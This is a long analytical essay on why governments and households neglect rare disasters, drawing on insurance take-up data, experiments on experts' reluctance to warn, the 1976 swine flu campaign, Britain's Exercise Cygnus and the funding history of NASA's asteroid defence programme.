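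Amnesia is one explanation, but a policy also ends when its owner moves house. In national surveys, 15.6 percent of people had moved within the past year. If policyholders moved at that rate and gave up their policies for no other reason, 84 percent of policies would remain after one year and 26 percent after eight. Moving would therefore explain much of the long-run decline but not the steep drop in the first year. The surveys also covered renters, who move more often than homeowners, so the true effect is smaller. Inertia could explain some of the rest, because a policy lapses if its owner does nothing when the bill comes.

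*Resources* reports that close to 30 percent of the policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old. This is compatible with the high dropout rate, because a count of current policies includes many that survived from earlier years and misses those that lapsed quickly.

Claims also affect how long people stay insured, though not always as availability would predict. Owners who made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than those who made none. Owners who claimed more than three quarters of their maximum cover dropped out sooner, even though their floods should have been the easiest to remember. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some had to leave ruined houses and that others believed a second flood was unlikely so soon after the first.

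Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, provides a better test of whether people forget disasters. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) compares the official flood zone with the land just outside it. Insurance rose sharply in both places after the storm, but inside the zone the increase disappeared after three years. The government requires people who receive disaster aid to carry flood insurance for three years, and the types of policy that people bought show that this rule caused the increase inside the zone. People there dropped their insurance because the requirement ended, not because they forgot the storm.

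Outside the zone the increase lasted for a decade or more. About 30 percent of the buildings within 250 metres of the zone had flooded, many probably for the first time, and their owners could buy insurance cheaply. Petkov and Ortega conclude that these owners raised their estimates of the risk and acted on them. This evidence comes from one storm in one city, but it contradicts the idea that people always forget, because those who learned something new from the disaster and could afford to act on it stayed prepared.

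### Forgetting or price?

The share of California homeowners with earthquake insurance fell from 30 percent in 1996, two years after the Northridge earthquake, to about 12 percent in 2008, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Fewer Quake Insurance Takers in California* (2008). An industry spokesman blamed the passage of time, which suggests that homeowners were forgetting the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Quake Coverage Has Shrunk in California* points instead to insurance that cost more and covered less after Northridge.

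Pothon, Gueguen and colleagues (2019), in *California earthquake insurance unpopularity*, used insurance data going back to the 1920s to try to separate the effect of underestimating the risk from the effect of high premiums. Adjusted for inflation, the average yearly premium rose from $606 in 1996 to $1,092 in 2008. The team modeled homeowners as weighing the premium against the chance of losing their house, and inferred that owners put that chance at 0.027 percent a year. This is about 70 percent of the rate in the historical record, so Californians seem to be too optimistic. But in the model, correcting their beliefs would raise the share with insurance only from 14 to 21 percent, while cutting the premium from $980, the 2016 average, to $310 would raise that share to half.

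These figures depend on strong assumptions. Pothon and colleagues did not ask anyone how likely an earthquake was, and they assumed that uninsured owners expect to lose the full value of their house. On that assumption, declining the insurance may not be a mistake. At the historical rate, a 0.038 percent yearly chance of losing a $604,000 house, the expected loss is about $230 a year, less than a quarter of the premium. Insurers calculate a higher expected loss, and a cautious owner might pay extra for security, but many uninsured owners may simply have decided that cover costs too much.

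The share of California homeowners' policies that come with earthquake cover has stayed between about 12 and 16 percent since 2002. This is further evidence against fading memories as the main cause of the earlier decline, which should otherwise have continued as the Northridge earthquake receded into the past. In 2025, 31 years after the earthquake, the share was 15.2 percent, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*.

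Price only partly explains people's decisions about insurance. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance*, studied flood policyholders after the government raised their heavily subsidised premiums. About a quarter cancelled, even though the insurance still cost less than a fair rate for their risk. Cancellations rose in periods of bad press about the reform, which suggests that people were reacting to the news coverage as well as to the price.

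### Asteroids and public opinion

People can care about dangers they have never experienced. Nobody alive has seen an asteroid destroy a city, but asteroid monitoring was the most popular of nine possible NASA goals in *Americans’ Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 American adults. Sixty percent called it a top priority, about the same as the 62 percent in 2018. Only 12 percent said this about sending astronauts to the Moon and 11 percent about sending them to Mars. Asteroid monitoring was a top priority for 64 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans, while monitoring the climate was one for about 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans.

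The laboratory results can explain part of this, because people give rare events plenty of weight when someone describes them, as a survey question does. Respondents also give up nothing by ranking asteroids high. A third of them had heard nothing about NASA in the past year, so a high ranking does not mean that many people would change their vote over asteroids. The ranking also does not show how much NASA should spend. A Moon landing costs far more than a telescope, so an agency could put asteroids first and still spend more on the Moon.

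Even with these qualifications, most Americans wanted asteroids monitored, so public opposition does not explain why the programme stayed small. Congress had also ordered the work, and it cost little by the standards of space exploration. Most of the evidence for the six biases comes from households that pay for their own protection and bear their own losses. Officials who plan an asteroid search spend other people's money and rely on written reports, so their reasons may have little in common with a homeowner's reasons for skipping flood insurance.

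## How warnings are lost between experts and decision makers

A minister usually learns of a danger from advisers, who may have heard about it from someone else. Experts may decide not to speak, or officials may distrust them because dangers predicted earlier did not occur. Even an organisation that accepts a warning may never finish the work the warning calls for.

### Why experts hold back

An expert who correctly gives a disaster a 5 percent chance will see no disaster 95 percent of the time. After ten such warnings about unrelated dangers, there is a 60 percent chance that none has come true. In that case, the expert seems to have raised ten false alarms, although every estimate was right.

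Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, tested whether this prospect keeps people quiet. In one of their ten studies, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5 percent chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. The warning was well worth giving, because even one million deaths, valued at the $1.3 million each that Glennerster and colleagues used for vaccine factories, would make the expected loss $65 billion.

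In one study, half the participants were told that their names would be public, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average willingness to warn was 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. Their fear of blame differed more, at 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously. In another study, 539 Americans imagined warning about a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected deaths were nearly equal, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. Elected local officials reported similar worries, as did 500 AI researchers asked about risks from AI.

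These fears are reasonable. People judged a decision to warn as less justified when no disaster followed, even though the warner could not have known the outcome. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake, which psychologists call *outcome bias*.

All these answers concern imagined situations, and the average participant still leaned slightly towards warning in public. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously, but their experiment may have overstated the benefits of anonymity, because it assured both groups that decision makers would take them seriously. A real official may give less weight to a warning from an unnamed source. Two other findings suggest simpler remedies. People were more willing to warn if others had already done so, and they blamed a warner less if the warner had said from the start that the danger was unlikely.

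### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, a US Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control found swine flu in him and three other men. At the request of the next health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed what followed in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

Scientists had reasons to worry. They believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Leading experts also assumed that a pandemic followed whenever the virus changed this much. By March, investigators had confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. But the investigators had found no spread between people outside the camp.

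A committee of outside experts met at the CDC on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but none gave a number aloud. CDC staff expected blame whatever they did. If a pandemic came, people who could not get vaccinated would be angry, and if it did not, the agency would be accused of "crying wolf" and wasting money. The fear of doing too little was stronger. One official asked the CDC's director, David Sencer, to imagine the public learning that the government had made a vaccine and left it in the refrigerator while people died.

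Officials dropped the uncertainty from the warning as they passed it up through the government. In his memo of 13 March, Sencer described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability, and an official answered "unknown". That morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans in 1976. Five days earlier, the estimated odds had been at least four to one against a pandemic.

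The missing number mattered because the government had to decide both whether to order the vaccine and whether to start giving it to people. Manufacturers needed an order at once, while they could still get enough eggs to grow the vaccine, but vaccination could have waited for a second outbreak. Committee member Russell Alexander asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered.

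The CDC's staff had a serious argument against waiting. Vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, and influenza could spread through a city in that time. The pace of the later campaign supports their argument. The campaign vaccinated 6.4 million people in one week in mid-November, and at that rate it would have needed 33 weeks to reach all 213 million Americans. Alexander expected vaccination to go much faster once an outbreak was close. The committee never worked out which view was right, so it never learned whether a stockpile would have been enough.

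Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. The vaccine had not caused the deaths. CDC officials had known that some people would die by coincidence soon after vaccination, because 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day. They had not prepared the public for such deaths, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated.

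In late November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people. The CDC now puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 400 cases. The pandemic never came, so the vaccine caused this harm without preventing any. Sencer and Millar (2006) argue in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the risk if swine flu had been spreading. They ran the campaign and have an interest in defending it, but they are probably right on this point.

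The 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign had a budget of $137 million. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2 percent, that was worth spending if the vaccine would prevent at least $6.9 billion of damage in a pandemic. Ordering the vaccine is therefore easy to defend, but giving it to tens of millions of healthy people before a second outbreak is harder to defend, because it exposed them to side effects that stockpiling the vaccine would have avoided.

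The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977. More than a year after the campaign, Neustadt and Fineberg found the officials and scientists involved still shaken by it: "cheeks flush, brows furrow, voices crack". But the experience did not stop later officials from acting. That same February, Califano released stored influenza vaccine for people at high risk, despite the reports of paralysis. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* says that planning before 1976 mostly reacted to viruses that had already appeared. Planning ahead of a pandemic became more common afterwards, so although the false alarm hurt the people who raised it, it may have improved preparation.

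### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Critics often cite past false alarms when a new warning comes. In 2009 the World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic, and its early calculations suggested two to seven million deaths. The official count was about 18,000. A former chief medical officer of Ontario called the agency "the World Hysteria Organization", and an American radio host used the same name in March 2020 to dismiss its concern about COVID-19, according to Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026).

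The 2009 pandemic was deadlier than it first seemed. Hallett (2024) gives a later estimate of 284,000 deaths in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs. She concludes that the pandemic's mildness nevertheless lulled British governments into a false sense of security. Critics' words alone cannot show that false alarms changed anyone's behaviour, because people who already distrust an agency will look for its past mistakes.

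In an experiment described by Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn of the University of Washington had people decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms. People followed the advice less when false alarms were very common, but slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no clear difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

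Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on decisions to evacuate. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites many reports of people refusing to leave after several needless evacuations, but notes that some may have been exhausted rather than distrustful. Distrust and exhaustion call for different remedies, because a more accurate probability does not help someone too exhausted to spend another night in a shelter. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator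 studies in which false collision alarms made drivers less likely to respond and others in which they made no difference.

False alarms can reduce compliance with later warnings, but they don't always. Most of the evidence comes from warnings that people receive often enough to learn how reliable they are, whereas a health official may hear only a few pandemic warnings in a career. Three warnings in a row will all be false alarms 86 percent of the time if each has a 5 percent chance of coming true, but only 12.5 percent of the time if each has a 50 percent chance. Three false alarms are therefore good evidence against an expert who put the chance of a pandemic at 50 percent, but almost none against one who put it at 5 percent. If the expert gave no number, the official can't tell which case applies.

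*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic loss* recommends graded volcano alerts that state a raised level of risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of predicting an eruption. Astronomers already give graded warnings about asteroids. The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 percent in early 2025, then fell close to zero after new observations.

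### Predictable surprises and Exercise Cygnus

Sometimes officials believe the experts' warnings, but their organisation still does too little. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins called the result a *predictable surprise*, an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders already had the information they needed to foresee it. The main examples in their 2004 book, *Predictable Surprises*, were the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron.

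In a typical case, leaders know about a problem that is getting worse, but fixing it would cost money now for an uncertain benefit later. Most people prefer to leave things as they are, and a small group may profit from the delay. To avoid being surprised, an organisation has to recognise the threat, give it priority and mobilise people to deal with it. Bazerman and Watkins argue that organisations fail because they do not look for threats, do not combine what different departments know, do not reward people for acting, or forget what they have learned.

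In October 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants held four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

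The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It set out 22 detailed lessons. The health service, social care and the system for handling the dead all needed ways to expand quickly. Care homes would need more support if hospitals moved patients into them to free up beds. Officials also needed a central store of plans and guidance, because they had relied on memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of reading the plans.

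At a ministerial committee meeting in February 2017, the prime minister, Theresa May, called pandemic influenza the greatest risk facing the country. But Hallett found that nobody there mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. The committee agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic and to look at more radical ways of stopping the spread. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month, but its work plan left out all three.

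The government then failed to prioritise the work. The ministerial committee last met in February 2017, and that August the head of the emergency planning secretariat reported that the programme still lacked resources. The board had been due to finish by early 2018, but later that year officials began moving staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials had finished a draft emergency bill and some work on excess deaths, but in June 2020, with the pandemic under way, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

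Having a board may have made the problem harder to see. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that its existence reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". Hallett describes a wider habit of creating processes to solve problems instead of solving them.

Bazerman and Watkins's account fits much of this record. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 kept exposing the same gaps in testing, isolation and hospital capacity, so the government was not learning from them. In February 2016 Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Nobody in the health department or its public health agency combined the findings of Alice and Cygnus to ask how Britain could stop a new disease that might cause a pandemic. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn that Alice had taken place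 until 2022.

Other parts of the account fit Britain less well. No group profited from leaving the country unprepared, and the staff who left pandemic planning went to other public work. The government had also failed to recognise the specific threat that arrived. In its public risk register before COVID-19, it estimated that a new infectious disease would kill no more than 100 people, although the World Health Organization had listed coronaviruses and an unknown "Disease X" as research priorities in 2018.

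Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that its governments and civil services had failed their citizens. She blamed an outdated strategy, an overcomplicated system, advisers who thought too much alike and ministers who did not challenge them enough. She also believes Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises. This is plausible, but acting on the 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have been enough. It would have helped hospitals and care homes but would not have created a system of mass testing, because the exercise began with the virus already widespread and did not test ways of stopping it. The earlier exercises on SARS, another coronavirus disease, were more relevant because they had pointed to contact tracing and quarantine.

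### Telling a good filter from neglect

Officials can fairly object that they receive many warnings and cannot know which will come true. A senior official told the inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government, to set other work aside. A no-deal exit from the European Union also had a date, unlike a pandemic. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that planning for no deal had left Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and built up stocks of critical medicines.

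Even a perfect filter would reject some warnings that later came true. Suppose a government hears 20 independent warnings, each giving a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion loss over the next decade, and full protection against any one of them costs $10 billion. The expected loss from each is $5 billion, so the government should not buy full protection against any of them. But the chance that at least one disaster will happen is still 64 percent. If one did, an inquiry would find a clear warning that officials had turned down, although they had decided correctly. Bazerman and Watkins studied cases that ended badly, so they could not show how often the same signs appear when nothing goes wrong.

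A good filter that rejects full protection would still let through worthwhile partial measures. A $2 billion measure that halved the loss from one of these dangers would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, which is more than it cost. Some measures, such as extra hospital capacity, would also help against several dangers at once.

An outsider can tell whether officials filtered a warning or neglected it by looking at what they wrote down before they knew the outcome. Officials who filtered it will have recorded the estimated probability of the threat, the measures they considered, why they rejected them, and what evidence would reopen the question. Alexander asked for the last of these in 1976. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* similarly advises people who hear a false alarm to ask what probability the danger deserves now, instead of dismissing the person who raised it.

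By this test, Britain's response to Cygnus was mostly neglect. The government called pandemic influenza its greatest risk and ordered the work, then left much of it unfinished without ever deciding to reject the warning. When officials discussed moving staff to Yellowhammer in November 2018, the board's chair reminded them that giving some work priority should not mean giving the rest less. That is impossible with a fixed number of staff, and the reminder let the board avoid deciding which risks to accept. The work was also behind schedule before Yellowhammer began. More than two emergencies a year interrupt other work, so a government that prepares for distant dangers only in quiet periods will seldom finish.

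Some of the neglected work was cheap. Between 2009 and January 2020, the health department committed only about £3.8 million to research projects designed to start as soon as a pandemic began, while its research institute spent more than £1 billion a year.

Hallett recommended that each government in the United Kingdom report to its legislature at least every three years on the main risks it faces. Each report would list the recommendations the government had accepted or rejected, compare the cost of accepting each risk with the cost of reducing it, and set a timetable for the work. The UK Government (2025) listed this recommendation as closed in June 2025. These reports would let outsiders challenge a rejected warning while there was still time to prepare.

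## Why asteroid defence had a legal mandate long before it had money

Congress took the asteroid warning more seriously than British ministers took the lessons of Cygnus. It accepted the danger and in 2005 wrote a target for finding asteroids into law, but for the next five years NASA spent less than $6 million a year on the search.

The American budget process allows Congress to order work without funding it. An *authorisation* law tells an agency what to do, but the money comes from a separate *appropriations* law, which Congress passes each year after the president submits a budget request. The 2005 law was an authorisation and named no sum. Leaving the search out of the budget request was therefore enough to stop it, without anyone having to reject it.

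### A harder search for the same money

NASA began Spaceguard, its first systematic search for near-Earth objects, in 1998 with $3 million to $5 million a year. The goal was to find 90 percent of those at least a kilometre across, and astronomers reached it with ground-based telescopes.

Lowering the minimum size from one kilometre to 140 metres made the job much bigger. There are more than 20 times as many objects above the lower limit, and the small ones are hard to see. The light an asteroid reflects depends on its area, so one 140 metres across is about 50 times fainter than a one-kilometre asteroid of the same material at the same distance.

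The budget did not grow to match the mandate. In 2009 the search received $3.7 million, less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). As Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society told ABC News, NASA missed the target because it lacked telescopes sensitive enough to see these objects. It lacked those telescopes because nobody had funded them.

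### When the money came

New laws and studies tended to follow a scare. An asteroid passed close to Earth in 1989, and the next year Congress ordered the study that led to Spaceguard. In 1994, the year a comet struck Jupiter, a House bill included a request for a survey of asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Congress set the target for finding asteroids at least 140 metres wide in 2005, a year after astronomers discovered Apophis.

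The budget rose at different times. Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, compared what presidents requested for asteroid work with what NASA received, and selected years show the pattern. An American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year. DART is a spacecraft NASA built to test whether it could deflect an asteroid.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) | Part spent on DART ($ million) |
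|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

By 2023 spending had reached $137.8 million, about 42 times the $3.3 million of 2008.

NASA made its first large request for search money in early 2010, when the Obama administration cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and began planning a trip to a near-Earth asteroid. It asked for five times as much, explaining that asteroids might be "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". In its request for 2014, NASA proposed to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. It also asked to double the search budget, partly to help find a suitable asteroid.

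The explosion over Chelyabinsk probably didn't contribute to that increase, because it happened in February 2013, after the White House had settled its budget request for 2014.

Dreier concludes that the search got money when it served a programme NASA already wanted. The arguments for the search itself had not changed since 2005. The dates fit this account, and NASA gave the reason in writing. But agencies write budget requests to persuade, so NASA may have mentioned astronauts to impress Congress. A National Research Council study of what larger budgets could achieve may also have prompted the 2010 request, since it had just been published and NASA cited it too. The study is a weaker explanation for the second increase, three years later.

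Human spaceflight seems to have mattered more for getting the money than for keeping it. NASA never sent astronauts to an asteroid, and in 2017 it dropped its plan to move one. The search budget dipped to $35 million in 2018 but never returned to $4 million.

### DART and NEO Surveyor

The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) had the support of the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun. DART would keep the laboratory's engineers employed, since it had no other planetary mission of its own to build next. Congress began adding money for DART in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it, and Dreier thinks the laboratory's needs explain the sudden interest. The mission also won support inside NASA because it gave several of the agency's centres a chance to test new technology. In September 2022 the spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small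 asteroid that circles a larger one, and changed its orbit.

NEO Surveyor had no such supporters at first. The telescope will orbit the Sun about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth and detect asteroids by the heat they give off, so it can find those that reflect little light. It can also search parts of the sky near the Sun that ground telescopes cannot. NASA considered it several times, under the earlier name NEOCam, for the Discovery programme, which chooses missions for their scientific value. The proposal reached the final round and received money for further study, but NASA never selected it.

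The judges acted reasonably. They had to pick the best science, and a telescope designed to complete a catalogue will often lose to a mission that could answer a new question about Venus or Mars. The telescope moved forward only after NASA gave planetary defence its own budget line, where the telescope no longer had to compete on scientific merit.

As a result, NASA paid for DART, a deflection test, before it committed to the telescope that would find most of the asteroids. In 2018 spending on DART rose from $16.1 million to $41 million, while the rest of the asteroid budget fell by about a fifth. Betts told ABC News that finding asteroids matters more, because "you can't do anything about it if you don't know it's there".

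Allies may not be the whole explanation, because DART was also much cheaper than NEO Surveyor. Its planned total cost in 2019 was about $314 million, roughly a fifth of the current estimate for that mission. A cheap mission with a quick, visible result is easier to approve, whoever supports it.

NASA's history shows that a legal target, repeated scares and a public that ranks asteroid monitoring first among the agency's goals are not always enough to bring money. One agency's history cannot show that a programme needs an ally, because that would require comparing it with programmes that had allies and failed, and with others that had none and succeeded. The pattern is also based on only three funding increases, and Dreier works for a group that campaigns for this spending, although anyone can check the budget figures. NEO Surveyor is a partial exception, since NASA eventually funded it openly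 as a defence mission.

### The cost of paying late

In May 2021 NASA estimated that NEO Surveyor would cost at most just under $1 billion and launch by June 2026. The project did not receive the money it requested for 2021. For 2023 it needed $174.2 million and got $90 million. By November 2022 the estimate had risen to $1.6 billion and the launch had moved to June 2028.

The NASA Office of Inspector General blames unstable funding for the increase. Some of it might have happened anyway, because the first figure was a preliminary estimate made before engineers had finished the design. But renegotiating contracts after the delay added $136 million. Putting off the missing $84.2 million for two years was worth less than $11 million, even at the highest official discount rate of 7 percent.

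A rough calculation gives an idea of whether the telescope is worth $1.6 billion. Suppose it raises the share of 140-metre objects found from 45 to 90 percent, and that governments can deflect any asteroid they find in time. Nugent and colleagues estimated the chance of an impact at about 9 in 100,000 each year. At that rate, there is about a 0.4 percent chance that, over a century, the telescope would let governments prevent an impact they otherwise could not. It would then pay for itself if the average impact did at least $400 billion of damage. That is equivalent to about 300,000 deaths, at the value of $1.3 million each that Glennerster and colleagues used for vaccine factories. Discounting at 2 percent a year would more than double the $400 billion threshold.

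An impact near a large city could easily do that much damage, but one in the open ocean might not. The calculation leaves out smaller asteroids, which hit more often and which the telescope will also find. It also doesn't account for other telescopes, which would eventually find some of the same objects. The case for the telescope is reasonable, but it depends more on uncertain assumptions than the case for vaccine factories does.

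### An office with one full-time official

In 2016 NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office to run the search and work with other agencies. When the NASA Office of Inspector General audited the work in June 2025, the office had one full-time civil servant. Part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three people, who had to oversee 42 tasks under eight goals. Some other NASA offices with a part in the plan did not know what they were supposed to do, and officials had little or no way to measure progress on four of the goals.

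NASA already knew about these problems. In 2023 one of its policy offices drafted a report on how the agency organised planetary defence, but never released it because staff expected senior managers to object. NASA announced in March 2025 that it was closing that policy office. The coordination office wrote its own assessment and asked for more staff and a higher rank for its director. A manager agreed that the director's job deserved a higher rank but said other positions had priority.

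Long-term planning also stalled, because the coordination office could not write a detailed plan without knowing how much funding to expect, and senior managers said they could not forecast funding without a detailed plan. Both positions were reasonable, and neither side had to take the blame for the missing plan.

A similar gap has held up a replacement for the radar at Arecibo. A study NASA funded in 2023 found that a new array of radar antennas could serve several agencies. But NASA does not build ground-based observatories, and the National Science Foundation builds them for purposes other than planetary defence. Neither agency had acted on the study by the time of the audit.

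Astronomers had found 24 percent of the 140-metre objects by September 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025. But they found only about 400 in 2024, down from nearly 500 in 2014. Reaching 90 percent means finding roughly 10,000 more, which would take about 25 years at the current rate. If NEO Surveyor launches in 2028 and works as planned, the search should reach 90 percent between 2038 and 2040.

Nearly all of the increase in the asteroid budget went to spacecraft. NASA (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024, including $255.7 million for the NEO Surveyor spacecraft. That left $41 million for everything else, including ground-based telescopes, orbit calculations and research on deflection. In 2014, before DART, the whole programme received $40.5 million. After inflation, the work that continues between missions was getting less in 2024 than in 2014.

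NASA expected the total to fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, when it would have finished building the telescope. Spending normally falls when construction ends, so the drop need not be a sign of neglect, but the lack of a new asteroid mission to follow the telescope is a concern. Scientists have recommended a practice mission to reach a small asteroid at short notice, as a spacecraft would have to do in an emergency.

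### The 2027 budget

Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, wrote in February 2025 that planetary defence "seems disproportionately underfunded" for the risks involved. The 2027 budget request, published in April 2026 while he was in charge, would cut NASA's science budget by 46 percent, to $3.9 billion. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 missions that would probably end. The NEO Surveyor telescope was not one of them, but the other large missions close to launch also kept their funding, so it may have been spared because it was nearly finished rather than because of its role in planetary defence.

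The request would cut funding for NASA's planetary science division, which pays for asteroid defence, by 26 percent, but it does not show whether planetary defence as a whole would gain or lose money. *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), a House Science Committee staff briefing paper for a hearing that month, noted that NASA had not yet published its 2026 spending plan, so nobody could compare individual programmes with the year before.

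Congress has resisted the cuts. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that in May the House Appropriations Committee approved $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor to keep the launch on schedule. That is about $22 million less than NASA had projected for 2027 a year earlier. On 12 November a Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion for NASA science, slightly more than in 2026. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) notes that the full House had still not passed its own bill six weeks into the fiscal year.

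NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. The telescope is due to launch by June 2028, more than 22 years after Congress set the target.

### Apophis and a date that cannot move

On 13 April 2029 the asteroid Apophis will pass closer to Earth than many communications satellites. An asteroid that large comes so close only about once in 7,500 years. Earth's gravity may change Apophis's spin and disturb its surface. Scientists would like to observe it before and after the flyby, because they would need to know how such an asteroid holds together to deflect one.

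NASA's OSIRIS-APEX spacecraft, which earlier brought back material from the asteroid Bennu, is on its way to Apophis and should arrive in late spring 2029, according to University of Arizona News' *Three years into its second mission, OSIRIS-APEX sets its sights on 2029*. In May 2025 the White House proposed cancelling the mission, but it was still flying in October 2026. Its lead scientist, Dani DellaGiustina, believes that its value for planetary defence helped save it. NEO Surveyor's defence purpose had hurt it in competitions judged on science, so such a purpose can help or harm a mission depending on who is choosing.

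OSIRIS-APEX will reach Apophis too late to study it closely before the flyby. Scientists asked NASA to send Janus, a pair of small spacecraft built for another mission and put into storage in 2023. NASA asked for ideas in 2024. In May 2025 its head of science, Nicky Fox, told Congress that NASA had looked for outside partners for an Apophis mission but could not find a way to do it without "significant budget" it did not have. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reports that Fox had not ruled out using Janus.

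The European Space Agency moved faster, signing a €63 million contract in October 2024 for preparatory work on Ramses, a spacecraft that will travel with Apophis as it passes Earth. Its member states had not yet agreed to pay for the full mission, according to ESA's *IAC 2024 Ramses contract signature* (2024). The early contract kept the mission possible, because waiting for full approval might have left too little time to build the spacecraft.

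According to the University of Bern's *RAMSES Mission Overview*, Japan joined the RAMSES mission in August 2025 and is providing the launch, and ESA's member states approved full funding that November. ESA signed the main construction contract in February 2026. By September, engineers had switched on the spacecraft's core for the first time (Tomaswick, 2026, *ESA And JAXA's Planetary Defense Mission Powers On For The First Time*). They plan to join the core to the propulsion module in spring 2027 and launch in April 2028, 26 months after the main contract was signed.

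In ESA's *Backbone of Ramses asteroid mission stands tall*, the mission manager, Paolo Martino, calls Ramses "a mission that literally cannot be late". The fixed date probably helped the mission get funding as well as move quickly. A minister who delays a general asteroid survey by a year can say that it will go ahead later, but a year's delay would have ended Ramses. Most distant dangers have no such deadline. Ramses also shows that a space agency can build an asteroid mission in just over two years if it has to, although engineers would have little time to fix a serious fault.

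### 2024 YR4 and the 1 percent rule

In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for telling the rest of the government about a possible impact. Since 2017 it has had a written rule for any asteroid more than 10 metres across with at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The coordination office prepares a notice, and NASA sends it to the White House, Congress and other agencies. NASA also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies that informs the United Nations. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group considers how to respond with spacecraft.

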